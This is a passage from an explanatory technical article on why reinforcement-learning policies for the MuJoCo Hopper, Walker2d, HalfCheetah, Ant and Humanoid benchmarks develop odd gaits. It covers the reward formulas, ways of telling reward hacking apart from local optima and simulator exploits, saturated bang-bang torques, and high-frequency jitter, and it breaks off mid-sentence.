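# Unnatural gaits and exploit behaviors in the Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid benchmarks

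## The five locomotion tasks and three kinds of unwanted gait

Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid are five simulated bodies on which researchers test reinforcement learning algorithms. Each body's task is to move forward as fast as possible. Learning algorithms often achieve this with movements that no designer intended, such as a two-legged body dragging one leg, a humanoid flailing its arms, or a body jittering or cartwheeling until the physics calculation breaks down. Researchers often call all of these reward hacking, although their causes differ considerably. Telling the causes apart requires some knowledge of the tasks, especially the formula that scores them.

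### Policies, returns and seeds

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes it in terms of an agent and an environment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. For a simulated robot, the action is a list of joint torques and the observation is mostly a list of positions and velocities. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here usually a neural network. An episode is a run of steps from a starting pose to an end, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return. The standard setup includes no examples of walking or running.

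Chance affects the network's initial weights, the noise that makes the agent try new actions, and small changes to the starting pose. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices, so two seeds give two independent runs. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran each candidate setting of most of their algorithms under five seeds. They ranked the settings by mean return minus standard deviation, which penalizes settings that work only occasionally.

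The algorithms that researchers run on these tasks mostly belong to four families:

- Policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), run the current policy, estimate which change to its parameters would raise the expected return, and take a step in that direction.
- Off-policy actor-critic methods, such as Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), store past steps, train a second network (the critic) to predict the return that follows an action, and shift the policy toward actions with higher predictions.
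- Evolution strategies and random search make random changes to the policy's parameters, run each altered policy for some episodes, and move the parameters toward the versions with the highest returns.
- Planning with a learned model means training a network to predict what an action will do, then comparing candidate action sequences inside those predictions before each real step.

### The five bodies

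All five tasks run on MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that DeepMind acquired in 2021 and released as open source in 2022. Duan and colleagues included versions of all five bodies in a benchmark of 31 control tasks. In 2016, OpenAI Gym, a software library with a common interface for such tasks, adopted a few tasks from that benchmark. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents the updated and maintained successor to Gym. In *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, dates the robot models to around 2012 and calls them unrealistic compared with actual robot systems, but says that hundreds, if not thousands, of papers use them.

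Hopper has a torso, thigh, leg and foot, and it moves on its one leg in a vertical plane. Walker2d adds a second leg. HalfCheetah also moves in a vertical plane and has a front leg, a back leg and a torso with a fixed head. Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. It is 75 cm tall but weighs only 911 grams. Humanoid has a torso, two legs and two arms, and six of its 17 motors drive the arms. The values below are the defaults for version 5, the current version, from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages.

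| Task | Actuators | Seconds per control step | Episode ends early if | Control-cost weight | Healthy bonus per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 0.008 | torso height is 0.7 m or less, or torso tilt reaches 0.2 rad | 0.001 | 1 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 0.008 | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, or torso tilt exceeds 1 rad | 0.001 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.05 | never | 0.1 | none |
| Ant | 8 | 0.05 | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m | 0.5 | 1 |
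| Humanoid | 17 | 0.015 | torso height leaves 1.0–2.0 m | 0.1 | 5 |

Walker2d and Ant episodes also end when a state value stops being finite, and a Hopper episode ends when almost any state value exceeds 100 in absolute value. HalfCheetah has no such check.

An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, which is 8 seconds of simulated time for Hopper and 50 for HalfCheetah. Towers and colleagues call this time limit truncation and distinguish it from termination, which depends on the state of the body. After a termination, the algorithm counts all future reward as zero, so an agent that falls loses all the reward it could still have earned. After a truncation, the algorithm should estimate the reward the agent would have gone on to earn. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race in which crossing the finish line is a termination, so a car that would crash just beyond it isn't penalized for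 the crash. OpenAI Gym did not clearly separate the two signals.

Reports from before version 5 concern slightly different tasks. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, so the body model may cause some of the asymmetry in older Walker2d gaits. In Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, the agent used to receive the healthy bonus even on steps in which the body had fallen. HalfCheetah behaves identically in versions 4 and 5. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page, repeating a run exactly requires the same simulator version as well as the same seed, because the order of floating-point operations changes between releases.

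### The reward, and what a return means in metres

All five tasks share one formula for the reward at each step:

reward = w_f · v − w_c · (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) + b

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second, a₁ to aₙ are the actions sent to the n actuators, w_c is the control-cost weight and b is the healthy bonus, if the task has one. The forward weight w_f is 1, except in Humanoid, where it is 1.25. Actions lie between −1 and 1, or between −0.4 and 0.4 in Humanoid. Ant and Humanoid also subtract a penalty for contact forces, which in Ant is at most about 0.04 per step.

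No reward term measures posture, symmetry or smoothness. The control cost depends on the size of each action and not on how it differs from the previous one, so a torque that flips between +0.5 and −0.5 at every step incurs the same penalty as a steady +0.5. Posture matters only through the termination rules. Hopper must keep its torso within about 11 degrees of upright, and Walker2d within about 57 degrees. The rules for Ant and Humanoid restrict only height. HalfCheetah has no termination rule, so it can run on its back, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes.

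Summed over an episode, the speed term depends only on the net distance covered, regardless of how the body moved. Speed is the displacement during a time step divided by the step's duration, so the speeds add up to the net distance divided by the duration of one step. Two gaits that end at the same point with the same total of squared actions therefore earn the same return, provided that neither ends the episode early and their contact costs are equal.

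A HalfCheetah return of 10,000 over 1,000 steps is 10 per step, which therefore means an average speed of about 10 metres per second. The control cost is at most 0.6 per step (six joints at full torque, 0.1 each), so the true average is between 10.0 and 10.6 metres per second. The body covers at least 500 metres in 50 simulated seconds, about the pace of a ten-second 100-metre sprint.

For the other bodies, the healthy bonus has to be subtracted from the return before calculating speed. Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for Hopper. Over a full episode, 1,000 of those points are bonus, and the remaining 2,800 correspond to 2.8 metres per second, or about 22 metres in 8 seconds. The control cost takes at most 3 points per episode from Hopper's return, but in Ant it can reach 4 points per step, four times the healthy bonus. A Humanoid return of 10,000 over a full episode includes 5,000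 points for staying up. The remaining 5 points per step, divided by the forward reward weight of 1.25, give roughly 4 metres per second if the costs are small. When an episode ends early, speed can't be calculated from the return unless the number of steps is also reported.

### The DeepMind Control Suite

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a second set of MuJoCo tasks, with similar bodies but a different scoring rule. Nearly every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, so the return for a 1,000-step episode is between 0 and 1,000. Falling does not end an episode. The cheetah's reward is its speed divided by 10, capped at 1, so running faster than 10 metres per second earns nothing more. A cheetah running at about 9 metres per second therefore scores 900 in the suite and would score around 9,000 in Gymnasium. The walker's reward, unlike that of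 Walker2d, includes terms for an upright torso and a minimum torso height. The hopper's reward combines torso height with forward speed.

The suite had no counterpart to Ant at first, but *dm_control (2020)*, a later description of the software, includes a quadruped. Researchers still use the suite heavily. *V-Simba* (2026) reports results on 18 of its tasks, and *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) reports results on 39.

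Tassa and colleagues also looked for unwanted solutions before release by running a variety of learning agents on every task and revising the designs until the physics seemed stable and impossible to exploit. However, they note that the humanoid can move in many ways, including running backwards or sideways, and consider this useful for studying local optima.

### Three causes behind one label

Formal definitions of reward hacking compare two reward functions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call the programmed reward a proxy and the designer's real aim the true reward. They say hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance under the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the optimized policy to earn less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. *Uncertainty-Aware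 Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a much broader definition, which requires only one situation in which the proxy far exceeds the true reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

These definitions are hard to apply to the five bodies because the tasks come with no written true reward and no base policy. The stated goal for HalfCheetah is to run forward as fast as possible, and its reward formula measures nearly that. Whether an ugly gait counts as hacking then depends on what the designers wanted but never wrote down. It is more useful to ask what caused a particular gait than whether the reward could be hacked in principle, since Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all stochastic policies, two reward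 functions are safe from hacking only if one of them is constant. Three causes are common, and each has its own test.

Some gaits look unnatural but are what the reward favors. The simulated physics is sound, the body really covers the distance, and no natural-looking gait is known to score higher. To test this, a researcher can train a natural-looking gait by adding a posture term to the reward, then score it with the original formula on the same version of the task. If it scores lower than the odd gait, the original formula favors the odd gait, and a designer who dislikes the result has to change the formula. The test covers only gaits that somebody has tried, so a higher-scoring natural gait could still turn up.

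A poor local optimum is a failure of search in which small changes to the policy do not improve the return, although a very different movement would earn far more. Duan and colleagues describe how this arises early in training. The body cannot yet travel far without falling, and the reward penalizes both falls and large actions, so staying at the origin or diving slowly forward looks like the best available choice. A single run with a much higher return on the same task, whether from another seed, another algorithm or longer training, is enough to show that the reward does not favor the original gait. Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, this is hardly hacking, since the agent scores badly even on the proxy reward. A strange gait that holds the best known score would be reclassified as a local optimum if someone later found a much faster one.

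In a simulator exploit, the score depends on an error in the simulated physics. MuJoCo advances time in small steps, and Tassa and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can make a simulation unstable and, in the extreme case, cause numerical overflow. Shorter steps are more stable but take more computation. Tassa and colleagues also cite "Sims' Law", after a 1994 paper by Karl Sims. The law holds that bugs that leak energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited".

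One can test for this by running the trained policy in a finer simulation at the same control interval. For HalfCheetah, one could cut the simulation step from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds and raise the number of simulation steps per action from 5 to 50, so that the policy still acts every 0.05 seconds. A collapse in the return is a reason for suspicion, though not proof, because a brittle policy may fail after any small change in the dynamics. Stronger evidence comes from physically impossible quantities, such as a body that gains more energy than its motors supply, or from retraining in the finer simulation to see whether the gait reappears.

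Running the simulator test before comparing returns makes sense because an exploit may well have the highest score on a task. Someone comparing only returns would then mistake it for a gait that the reward favors.

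## Policies that use only the extreme actions

Every motor in the five tasks accepts any command between a lower and an upper limit. Trained policies often jump between the two limits and use little of the range between them. Engineers call this bang-bang control and call an action at either limit saturated. Practitioners knew the pattern informally, but its cause was still largely an open question when Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, offered an explanation from optimal control theory and tested it in simulation. Their explanation concerns the size of the torque, while how quickly the torque alternates is a separate question that belongs with jitter.

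### The derivation from the maximum principle

Seyde and colleagues start from a simplified problem in continuous time, with a single motor and no randomness. The state s contains positions and velocities, the action a lies between −1 and 1, and the state changes at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a

Here f(s) describes how the body moves with the motor off, and g(s) describes how strongly the motor acts on it. The key assumption is that a enters linearly, so doubling the torque doubles its contribution to the acceleration. Rigid bodies with torque motors behave this way, although contact forces at the feet make the dynamics more complicated. The controller has to maximize the total over time of r(s) − c(a), a reward for the state minus a cost for the action.

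Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical theorem of optimal control, gives a condition that the best controller must satisfy at every moment. The condition uses a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)·a)

The vector p is the costate. It measures how much more future reward the controller would collect if a given position or velocity were slightly larger. At each moment along the best path, the best action is the one that makes H largest. Only two terms contain a, so the choice comes down to maximizing λa − c(a), where λ = p·g(s). In words, λ is the future reward that one unit of torque buys now. The answer depends on the cost:

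- **No action cost.** The expression λa is a straight line, and a straight line over an interval is highest at one end. The best action is +1 if λ is positive and −1 if λ is negative. Only the sign matters, so a torque that helps very slightly should still be at full strength.
- **A cost of |a|.** Torque is worth its cost only if |λ| is greater than 1, and then full torque is best. Otherwise the best action is zero. The result is bang-off-bang control, with three values.
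- **A cost of a².** The expression λa − a² is a parabola with its peak at a = λ/2, so the best action is intermediate whenever |λ| is below 2.

The first two results have an exception when λ stays at exactly zero for a while (or at ±1 with the absolute-value cost), because the condition then no longer determines the action. During such a stretch, called a singular arc, the best torque may be intermediate, and a bang-bang controller could reproduce its effect only by switching infinitely often, which is called chattering. A policy in a simulator with a fixed time step can't switch infinitely fast, but it can switch at every step.

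The principle also needs further assumptions to hold in discrete time. Seyde and colleagues judged the continuous-time result a good approximation for their own tasks because those run at 40 to 100 decisions per second. Hopper and Walker2d run at 125 decisions per second and Humanoid at about 67, but HalfCheetah and Ant run at only 20. A leg can move a long way in a twentieth of a second, so for those two bodies the effect of a torque on later reward may be far from linear.

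### The quadratic cost in the Gym tasks

The reward in all five Gym tasks subtracts a quadratic control cost, so the third case applies. With a cost weight c, the best action maximizes λa − ca². Setting the derivative λ − 2ca to zero gives

a = λ/2c

if that value lies within the limits, and the nearer limit if it does not. With limits of ±1, the action therefore saturates once |λ| reaches 2c. A quadratic cost does not rule out bang-bang control. It produces intermediate torques only where the torque has little effect on future reward, and how little depends on c.

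In HalfCheetah, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2 points of return, which corresponds to one centimetre of extra distance at 0.05 seconds per step. Full torque at one joint for one step is therefore the best choice if it carries the body at least a centimetre further by the end of the episode than no torque would. If full torque would add less than a centimetre, the best torque is proportionally smaller. The table gives the same calculation for all five bodies, using the version 5 weights.

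| Task | Extra distance at which full torque for one step becomes best | Cost of full torque at every joint for a whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.016 mm | 3 points |
| Walker2d | 0.016 mm | 6 points |
| HalfCheetah | 10 mm | 600 points |
| Ant | 50 mm | 4,000 points |
| Humanoid | 0.4 mm | 272 points |

These distances are rough because the calculation treats the effect of torque as linear and leaves out the discounting that most algorithms apply to later rewards. In every task except HalfCheetah, a torque that prevents a fall also lets the agent keep collecting healthy bonuses, which makes full torque worthwhile at even smaller distances.

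At full torque, HalfCheetah loses 600 points to the action penalty, or 6% of a return of 10,000. Halving every torque would recover 450 of those points, because the penalty scales with the square of the action. Running 0.45 metres per second faster would add the same amount. A full-torque gait that returns 10,000 runs at 10.6 metres per second, so a half-torque gait would earn a higher return only if it lost less than about 4% of that speed, staying above 10.15 metres per second.

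The same 600 points matter much more early in training. A cheetah that moves at 1 metre per second earns 1,000 points for speed, and full torque would cancel more than half of them. The incentive to use small torques therefore weakens as the gait improves. In Hopper and Walker2d, the control cost is negligible throughout training. An Ant at full torque would have to run at 4 metres per second to offset its control cost. From the reward formula alone, one would expect the most saturation in Hopper and Walker2d and the least in Ant.

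### Two-valued policies on the Control Suite

Most continuous-control policies are Gaussian. For each joint the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the agent draws the torque from that normal distribution. Seyde and colleagues replaced this with a Bernoulli distribution, a weighted coin flip between the joint's lower and upper torque limits. A body with six joints then has only 64 possible actions.

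They made this change in PPO, SAC, Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO) and DreamerV2. MPO is an off-policy method that gives more weight to sampled actions with high predicted value and then fits the policy to the weighted sample. DreamerV2 learns a predictive model from camera images and trains its policy inside that model. They ran each version with four seeds on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including Cheetah Run, Walker Walk, Quadruped Run and Humanoid Walk. Humanoid Walk and Cartpole Swingup, in which a moving cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, have a quadratic penalty on actions. The other six tasks have none.

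The two-valued policies generally matched the Gaussian ones. On Cartpole Swingup, the two-valued policy swung the pole up and held it there, but it kept incurring a penalty for using full force while balancing, when a small force would have been enough. Two-valued SAC did worse on the cartpole tasks, where it tended to settle on a policy too early. Two-valued DreamerV2 did badly on Finger Spin, where the Gaussian version also had trouble.

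Equal returns show that two torque values are enough, but they don't show that ordinary policies use only two. To test this, Seyde and colleagues sorted the actions of trained Gaussian MPO policies into 11 bins per joint over an episode of 1,000 steps. The actions were concentrated in the outermost bins, most clearly on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. On Cartpole Swingup, the policy used extreme forces during the swing and near-zero forces while balancing, as expected under a quadratic cost. On Humanoid Walk, the pattern varied by joint and seed.

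Exploration could still explain part of the equality in returns. A two-valued policy always acts at full strength, so it might find good movements sooner and make up for its coarse control. Seyde and colleagues removed most of this advantage with an imitation test, in which a student policy acted in the environment and a trained Gaussian teacher supplied the action it should have taken in each state. They compared a Gaussian student with a two-valued student that learned from the teacher's actions rounded to the limits. Both learned about equally well on every task except Humanoid, where the two-valued student did clearly worse, so at least some of the teacher's intermediate torques mattered on that task.

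The imitation test is weaker evidence of saturation than the histograms. A heavy limb smooths out abrupt changes in torque, so alternating between the limits can have nearly the same effect as a steady intermediate torque. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) makes the same point about bang-bang controllers in general. A student could therefore succeed by alternating between the limits even if its teacher often used intermediate torques.

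Seyde and colleagues also checked whether two-valued policies are more fragile than Gaussian ones. They trained both kinds on cartpole, walker and quadruped bodies with altered mass, shape, friction or damping. In a separate test, they delayed trained policies' sensor readings by six steps, added noise, made readings freeze or drop out, or cut the control rate to between a tenth and a quarter of normal. The two kinds performed similarly in both tests. Both tests were in simulation, where motors do not overheat or wear out.

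More recent results are mixed. In *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026) ran two-valued PPO and MPO on eight Control Suite tasks, with seven seeds for most entries and a million steps per run. Two-valued MPO had the highest mean score of the seven methods on both walker tasks, with 967 out of 1,000 on Walker Walk and 738 on Walker Run. Two-valued PPO reached only 548 on Walker Walk. On Cheetah Run, two-valued MPO averaged 648, but its results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 244. SGQN, which chooses among up to nine torque levels per joint, averaged 788 with a standard deviation of 37. These averages correspond to speeds of roughly 6.5 and 7.9 metres per second. Because the comparison includes no Gaussian policy, the effect of restricting actions to two values can't be determined from it, although 967 on Walker Walk leaves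 little room for improvement.

Results for Q-learning with coarse actions are less consistent. Q-learning trains a network to predict the return of each available action and then picks the best one. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) reports that this approach, with a separate prediction for each joint and only extreme torques, matches the best actor-critic methods. Nooranbakht and colleagues ran a version of the same method with three torque levels and got 172 on Cheetah Run, but did not investigate the gap. Their code updated this baseline's network once every eight steps and their own method's network every step, so the low score is weak evidence against the original result.

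### What action penalties change

Designers can discourage saturated torques by adding a cost for them. Seyde and colleagues first tried this on a pendulum, a problem small enough to solve numerically. The optimal policies matched the derivation, using two torque values without a cost, three with an absolute-value cost and a continuous range with a quadratic cost. Under the absolute-value cost, however, a Gaussian policy learned much faster than a three-valued one, even though three values are optimal, because the three-valued policy spent many of its exploratory steps at zero torque.

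Torque penalties can also prevent an agent from discovering the task. Seyde and colleagues made versions of the cartpole, walker and quadruped tasks in which most states give no reward, then added a quadratic torque penalty. Gaussian and three-valued policies failed because they reduced their torques to avoid the penalty, rarely reached a rewarding state and ended with returns of about zero. Two-valued policies solved the tasks because all their actions incur the same penalty, so they could not reduce it by holding still. At full torque, the penalty was 0.5 points per step, half the maximum reward. For a HalfCheetah with a return of 10,000, the full-torque penalty is 6% of the return, so the failure does not transfer directly to a trained cheetah. It is more relevant early in training, when HalfCheetah's speed reward is small compared with its torque penalty.

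On the ordinary walker and quadruped tasks, the researchers compared a quadratic penalty with a penalty on the difference between successive actions, for which they added the previous action to the observation. Both made the torques smaller or smoother, as intended. However, the resulting gaits were only slightly more robust to the sensor and timing disturbances, and the penalized quadruped scored lower than the unpenalized one under the original reward.

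### How clipping and squashing add to saturation

The maximum principle explains why extreme torques may be optimal. Gaussian policies can also produce them for a reason that has little to do with optimality. A normal distribution is unbounded, so the agent will sometimes sample a torque beyond the motor's limits, which the software has to convert into one the motor can deliver.

The simplest conversion is clipping, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) points out that this piles up probability at the two limits. With a Gaussian of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 32% of draws fall outside the range from −1 to 1. Humanoid's range is only −0.4 to 0.4, so an untrained policy with the same distribution would send each motor a torque at the limit on 69% of steps.

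Training can then move the mean out of range. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the clipped action equals the upper limit of 1 about 98% of the time. A distribution confined to the range, such as the Beta distribution, must become almost deterministic to pick values near a limit that often. If the software clips the action before passing it to the environment, the reward also does not discourage a mean far out of range, because a draw of 5 produces the same motion and control cost as a draw of 1.

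Some researchers go further and claim that clipping biases learning toward the limits. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), a paper about a legged robot on a skateboard, describes a feedback loop in which out-of-range draws increase the policy's spread, which leads to more out-of-range draws. *SOMA* (2026) cites a similar boundary bias as a reason to use a Beta distribution. Fujita and Maeda's proof contradicts this for the usual setup, in which the environment clips the action and the algorithm computes its gradient from the original draw. The gradient is then correct on average, though noisier than necessary. The proof does not cover implementations that put the clipped action into the gradient formula.

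The gradient estimate that Fujita and Maeda propose as a remedy differs from the standard one only for out-of-range draws, so its effect on training gives some indication of how common those draws are in the Gym tasks. Used with PPO on Humanoid, over 10 million steps and 50 seeds, it raised the average return during training from 3,107 to 3,650, so out-of-range draws must have been frequent enough there to affect learning. On HalfCheetah, over 1 million steps, Fujita and Maeda found no reliable difference.

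SAC, as described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), instead draws an unbounded number u and sends the action a = tanh(u), a smooth function whose value always lies between −1 and 1. For example, u = 3 gives an action of 0.995. Gradients passing back through tanh are multiplied by 1 − a², which is 0.19 at an action of 0.9 and about 0.02 at 0.99, so a network output that has drifted far from zero moves back very slowly.

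SAC counteracts the drift with its entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the actions. Squashing maps a wide range of u to a narrow band of actions near each limit, so the probability density there becomes very high. The entropy bonus penalizes high density and pushes the policy back toward the middle of the range.

*Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) tests whether the shrinking learning signal near the action limits is a handicap when extreme actions are best. A cart has to come to rest at a target as fast as possible, and the known solution is full thrust in one direction followed by full thrust in the other. Ordinary SAC took 31.6 steps on average over ten seeds, about 4% more than the 30.3 of a hand-built bang-bang controller, although only 32% of its actions were above 0.9 in magnitude. Restoring the signal near the limits raised that share to 99%, but the cart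 then reached its target from only 2% of the starting positions, because the policy no longer switched direction at the right time. This is a small experiment by one independent researcher, but it shows that the share of extreme actions can be a poor guide to how well a policy performs.

### Measurements on the Gym tasks

Seyde and colleagues worked almost entirely with Control Suite tasks, most of which have no action cost, so applying their result to the Gym bodies is an inference. The threshold calculation supports it, but the few direct measurements are less clear.

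Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL*, recorded SAC's actions during training on the Gym versions of Humanoid and Walker2d, with and without the entropy bonus. They show one joint per task, which they describe as representative. On Humanoid without the bonus, the network's outputs before squashing were mostly beyond ±10, so the torque was mostly at one limit or the other and the agent practically stopped exploring with that joint. With the bonus, the outputs stayed mostly within ±1.5 and the returns were much higher, so saturation on Humanoid was in this case a symptom of failed learning.

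On Walker2d the outputs stayed mostly within ±1, both with and without the bonus. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the torque before exploration noise was mostly below about three quarters of the limit. This fits the theory poorly, because Walker2d's control cost is almost zero and the derivation would put nearly every action at a limit. The recording covers only one joint, in ten samples of 1,000 steps taken at intervals during training, so the other joints or the finished policy may have looked different. Another possibility, suggested by Shamass's cart, is that a policy loses so little return by stopping short of the limits that training barely pushes it further.

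Wang and colleagues also built an algorithm that restrains the outputs directly. Whenever the average magnitude of the outputs across joints exceeds 1, it scales them down until the average is 1. The average torque across joints, before exploration noise, then cannot exceed 76% of the limit at any step. Individual joints can still saturate, but not all at once. This algorithm matched SAC on five Gym tasks, including HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Without the scaling, its returns fluctuated wildly and fell sharply on Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Matching SAC's scores at the time therefore did not require full torque at every joint. This comparison does not show whether the highest scores known today require it.

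*Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of torques beyond 95% of the limit in related tasks, where Ant and Humanoid bodies have to reach goals in mazes. It compares two algorithms, with three seeds each. In a simple U-shaped maze, Ant policies saturated 13% of their torques under the first algorithm and 17% under the second. In the hardest Ant maze, the shares were 61% and 36%. For the Humanoid in the U-shaped maze, they were 0.7% and 92%. Both algorithms used the same reward and body, so a difference that large has to come from how they learn.

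Several groups have replaced continuous torques in the Gym tasks with a fixed list of levels. In *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019), policies with 7, 11 or 15 levels per joint clearly beat Gaussian policies on Humanoid. *Distributions as Actions* (2025) used seven levels on 20 tasks, including Humanoid, and got returns comparable to those with continuous torques. *RN-D* (2026) varied the number of levels from 21 to 1,001. A small number was enough for strong results on Humanoid, and performance declined when the number became very large. Fine control of torque thus seems to matter little for the return in these tasks. However, all three papers included intermediate levels, so they did not test whether the two limits alone would be enough.

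*StaQ* (2025) describes a scheme for MuJoCo tasks in which at most one joint receives full torque at a time and the others receive none. HalfCheetah would then have 13 possible actions. This is more restrictive than a two-valued (bang-bang) policy, which can drive every joint at once, so a poor return under the scheme would not show that bang-bang control performs poorly.

### Whether saturation is a failure of learning

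If extreme torques maximize the stated reward, a policy that uses them has optimized the reward as written, and any fault lies in the reward's design. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) describes bang-bang policies as reward-optimal but warns that on real machines they can waste energy and increase wear. Seyde and colleagues argue that benchmarks need more than return to compare algorithms intended for real robots, because an agent can raise its return by exploiting peculiarities of the simulation or the task.

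This defence is strongest for the Control Suite tasks without an action cost, where the derivation applies most directly. It also fits the penalized quadruped result, where smoother torques came with a lower score under the original reward. But the penalty may instead have interfered with exploration, as it did in the tasks with rare rewards, and the agent may have missed a smooth gait that scores just as well. Starting from the unpenalized gait and introducing the penalty gradually could help distinguish these explanations, because the agent would not have to learn to walk while being penalized for torque.

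Whether the reward favors saturated torques has to be checked case by case on the Gym tasks. On Humanoid, SAC without its entropy bonus saturated its torques and scored far worse than a version that did not, so saturation alone is not evidence that the reward favors it. A researcher who suspects that the squashing function is responsible can retrain with Wang and colleagues' scaling. If the return stays the same or improves, the policy did not need full torque at every joint.

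Even where saturated torques are the best choice, they are weak evidence that the gait as a whole is optimal. The maximum principle is a necessary condition for optimality, and a movement that is only locally optimal can satisfy it too. For example, full torque may be the best way to drive the joints of a cheetah running on its back, but an upright gait could still be faster.

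## High-frequency jitter and vibrating gaits

Bang-bang control is about the size of a torque, while jitter is about how quickly the torque alternates. A policy can show either one without the other, as in these two torque sequences for one HalfCheetah joint:

- Ten steps of +1, then ten steps of −1, repeated. This is bang-bang control without jitter. The torque is always at a limit but reverses only once every half second.
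- +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and so on. This is jitter without bang-bang control. The torque reverses at every step but never exceeds a tenth of the limit.

### How fast each body can jitter

A torque takes at least two control steps to complete one full alternation, one in each direction. HalfCheetah and Ant have a control step of 0.05 seconds, so their torques can alternate at most 10 times per second. Hopper and Walker2d have a step of 0.008 seconds, which allows up to 62.5 alternations per second. Humanoid's limit is about 33 per second.

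This limits jitter in a fast HalfCheetah. At 10 metres per second, a cheetah that covers 2 metres per stride takes five strides per second, so its torques can alternate at most twice as fast as its legs cycle. Hopper and Walker2d can alternate their torques much faster relative to their strides. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) observed in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* that neural networks seem more prone to jitter when they can act much faster than the body can respond.

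### Where jitter comes from

One source is a network whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express this as

da/dt = J · ds/dt

Here ds/dt is how fast the observed state changes, and J is the change in torque per unit change in each observation. Joint velocities change abruptly when a foot hits the ground, and a network with a large J turns that into an abrupt change in torque. On a real robot, sensor noise adds a second term, J times the rate at which the noise changes. The standard simulated tasks have no sensor noise, so jitter there must come from the first term or from randomness in the policy.

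Mysore and colleagues showed that jitter can arise without legs, contacts or noise. In their toy problem, an agent observes its distance from a goal on a line and chooses how far to move. The ideal action equals the distance, so the ideal policy is smooth and the reward doesn't favor jitter. But the learning algorithms they tested tended to learn a nearly two-valued response, which overshoots the goal and then overcorrects. For example, an agent that starts half a unit from the goal and always moves one unit toward it will jump back and forth across the goal forever. They suggest that oscillation learned early in training is a local optimum that the agents fail to leave.

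Exploration noise is another source of jitter. During training, most algorithms draw a new random torque at each step. If the draws have a standard deviation of 0.5 around a constant mean, the difference between successive torques has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A video recorded with sampled actions can therefore show jitter even when the network's mean output is smooth. Ahn and colleagues avoid this by scoring the mean action after training, so the jitter they measure comes from the network itself.

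The reward doesn't penalize changes in action, so the control cost discourages jitter only indirectly. Making a steady torque alternate by ±0.3 raises the average squared torque by 0.09. If every joint does this for a whole episode, the extra penalty is 0.27 points in Hopper, 54 in HalfCheetah and 360 in Ant. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) raised Hopper's control-cost weight 500-fold, to 0.5, to encourage smoother actions.

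Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, trace jitter to the critic. For one joint and one observation, they show that the action with the highest predicted return Q changes with the state at the rate

da*/ds = −Q_sa / Q_aa

Q_sa measures how much the slope of Q along the action axis changes with the state, and Q_aa measures how sharply Q curves around its peak. If Q is nearly flat there, Q_aa is close to zero, and a tiny change in the state can move the best action a long way. *ZAPS-DA* (2026) also attributes jitter to flat critics and adds that a critic evaluates each state-action pair separately, so it cannot penalize inconsistency between successive actions. However, even a perfect critic would not penalize jitter itself, because the reward does not.

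The formula holds only when the best action lies strictly between the torque limits and Q curves downward there. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary critics met the curvature condition in only 14–47% of visited states. They also say that actions rarely reach the limits in practice, but Seyde and colleagues' histograms from several Control Suite tasks conflict with this. The critic can't be the whole explanation, because PPO policies also jitter, and PPO doesn't train them by following the gradient of an action-value critic.

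### Measuring smoothness

Mysore and colleagues introduced the measure that most later papers use. A Fourier transform splits the sequence of torques into sine waves of different frequencies, and the smoothness score is

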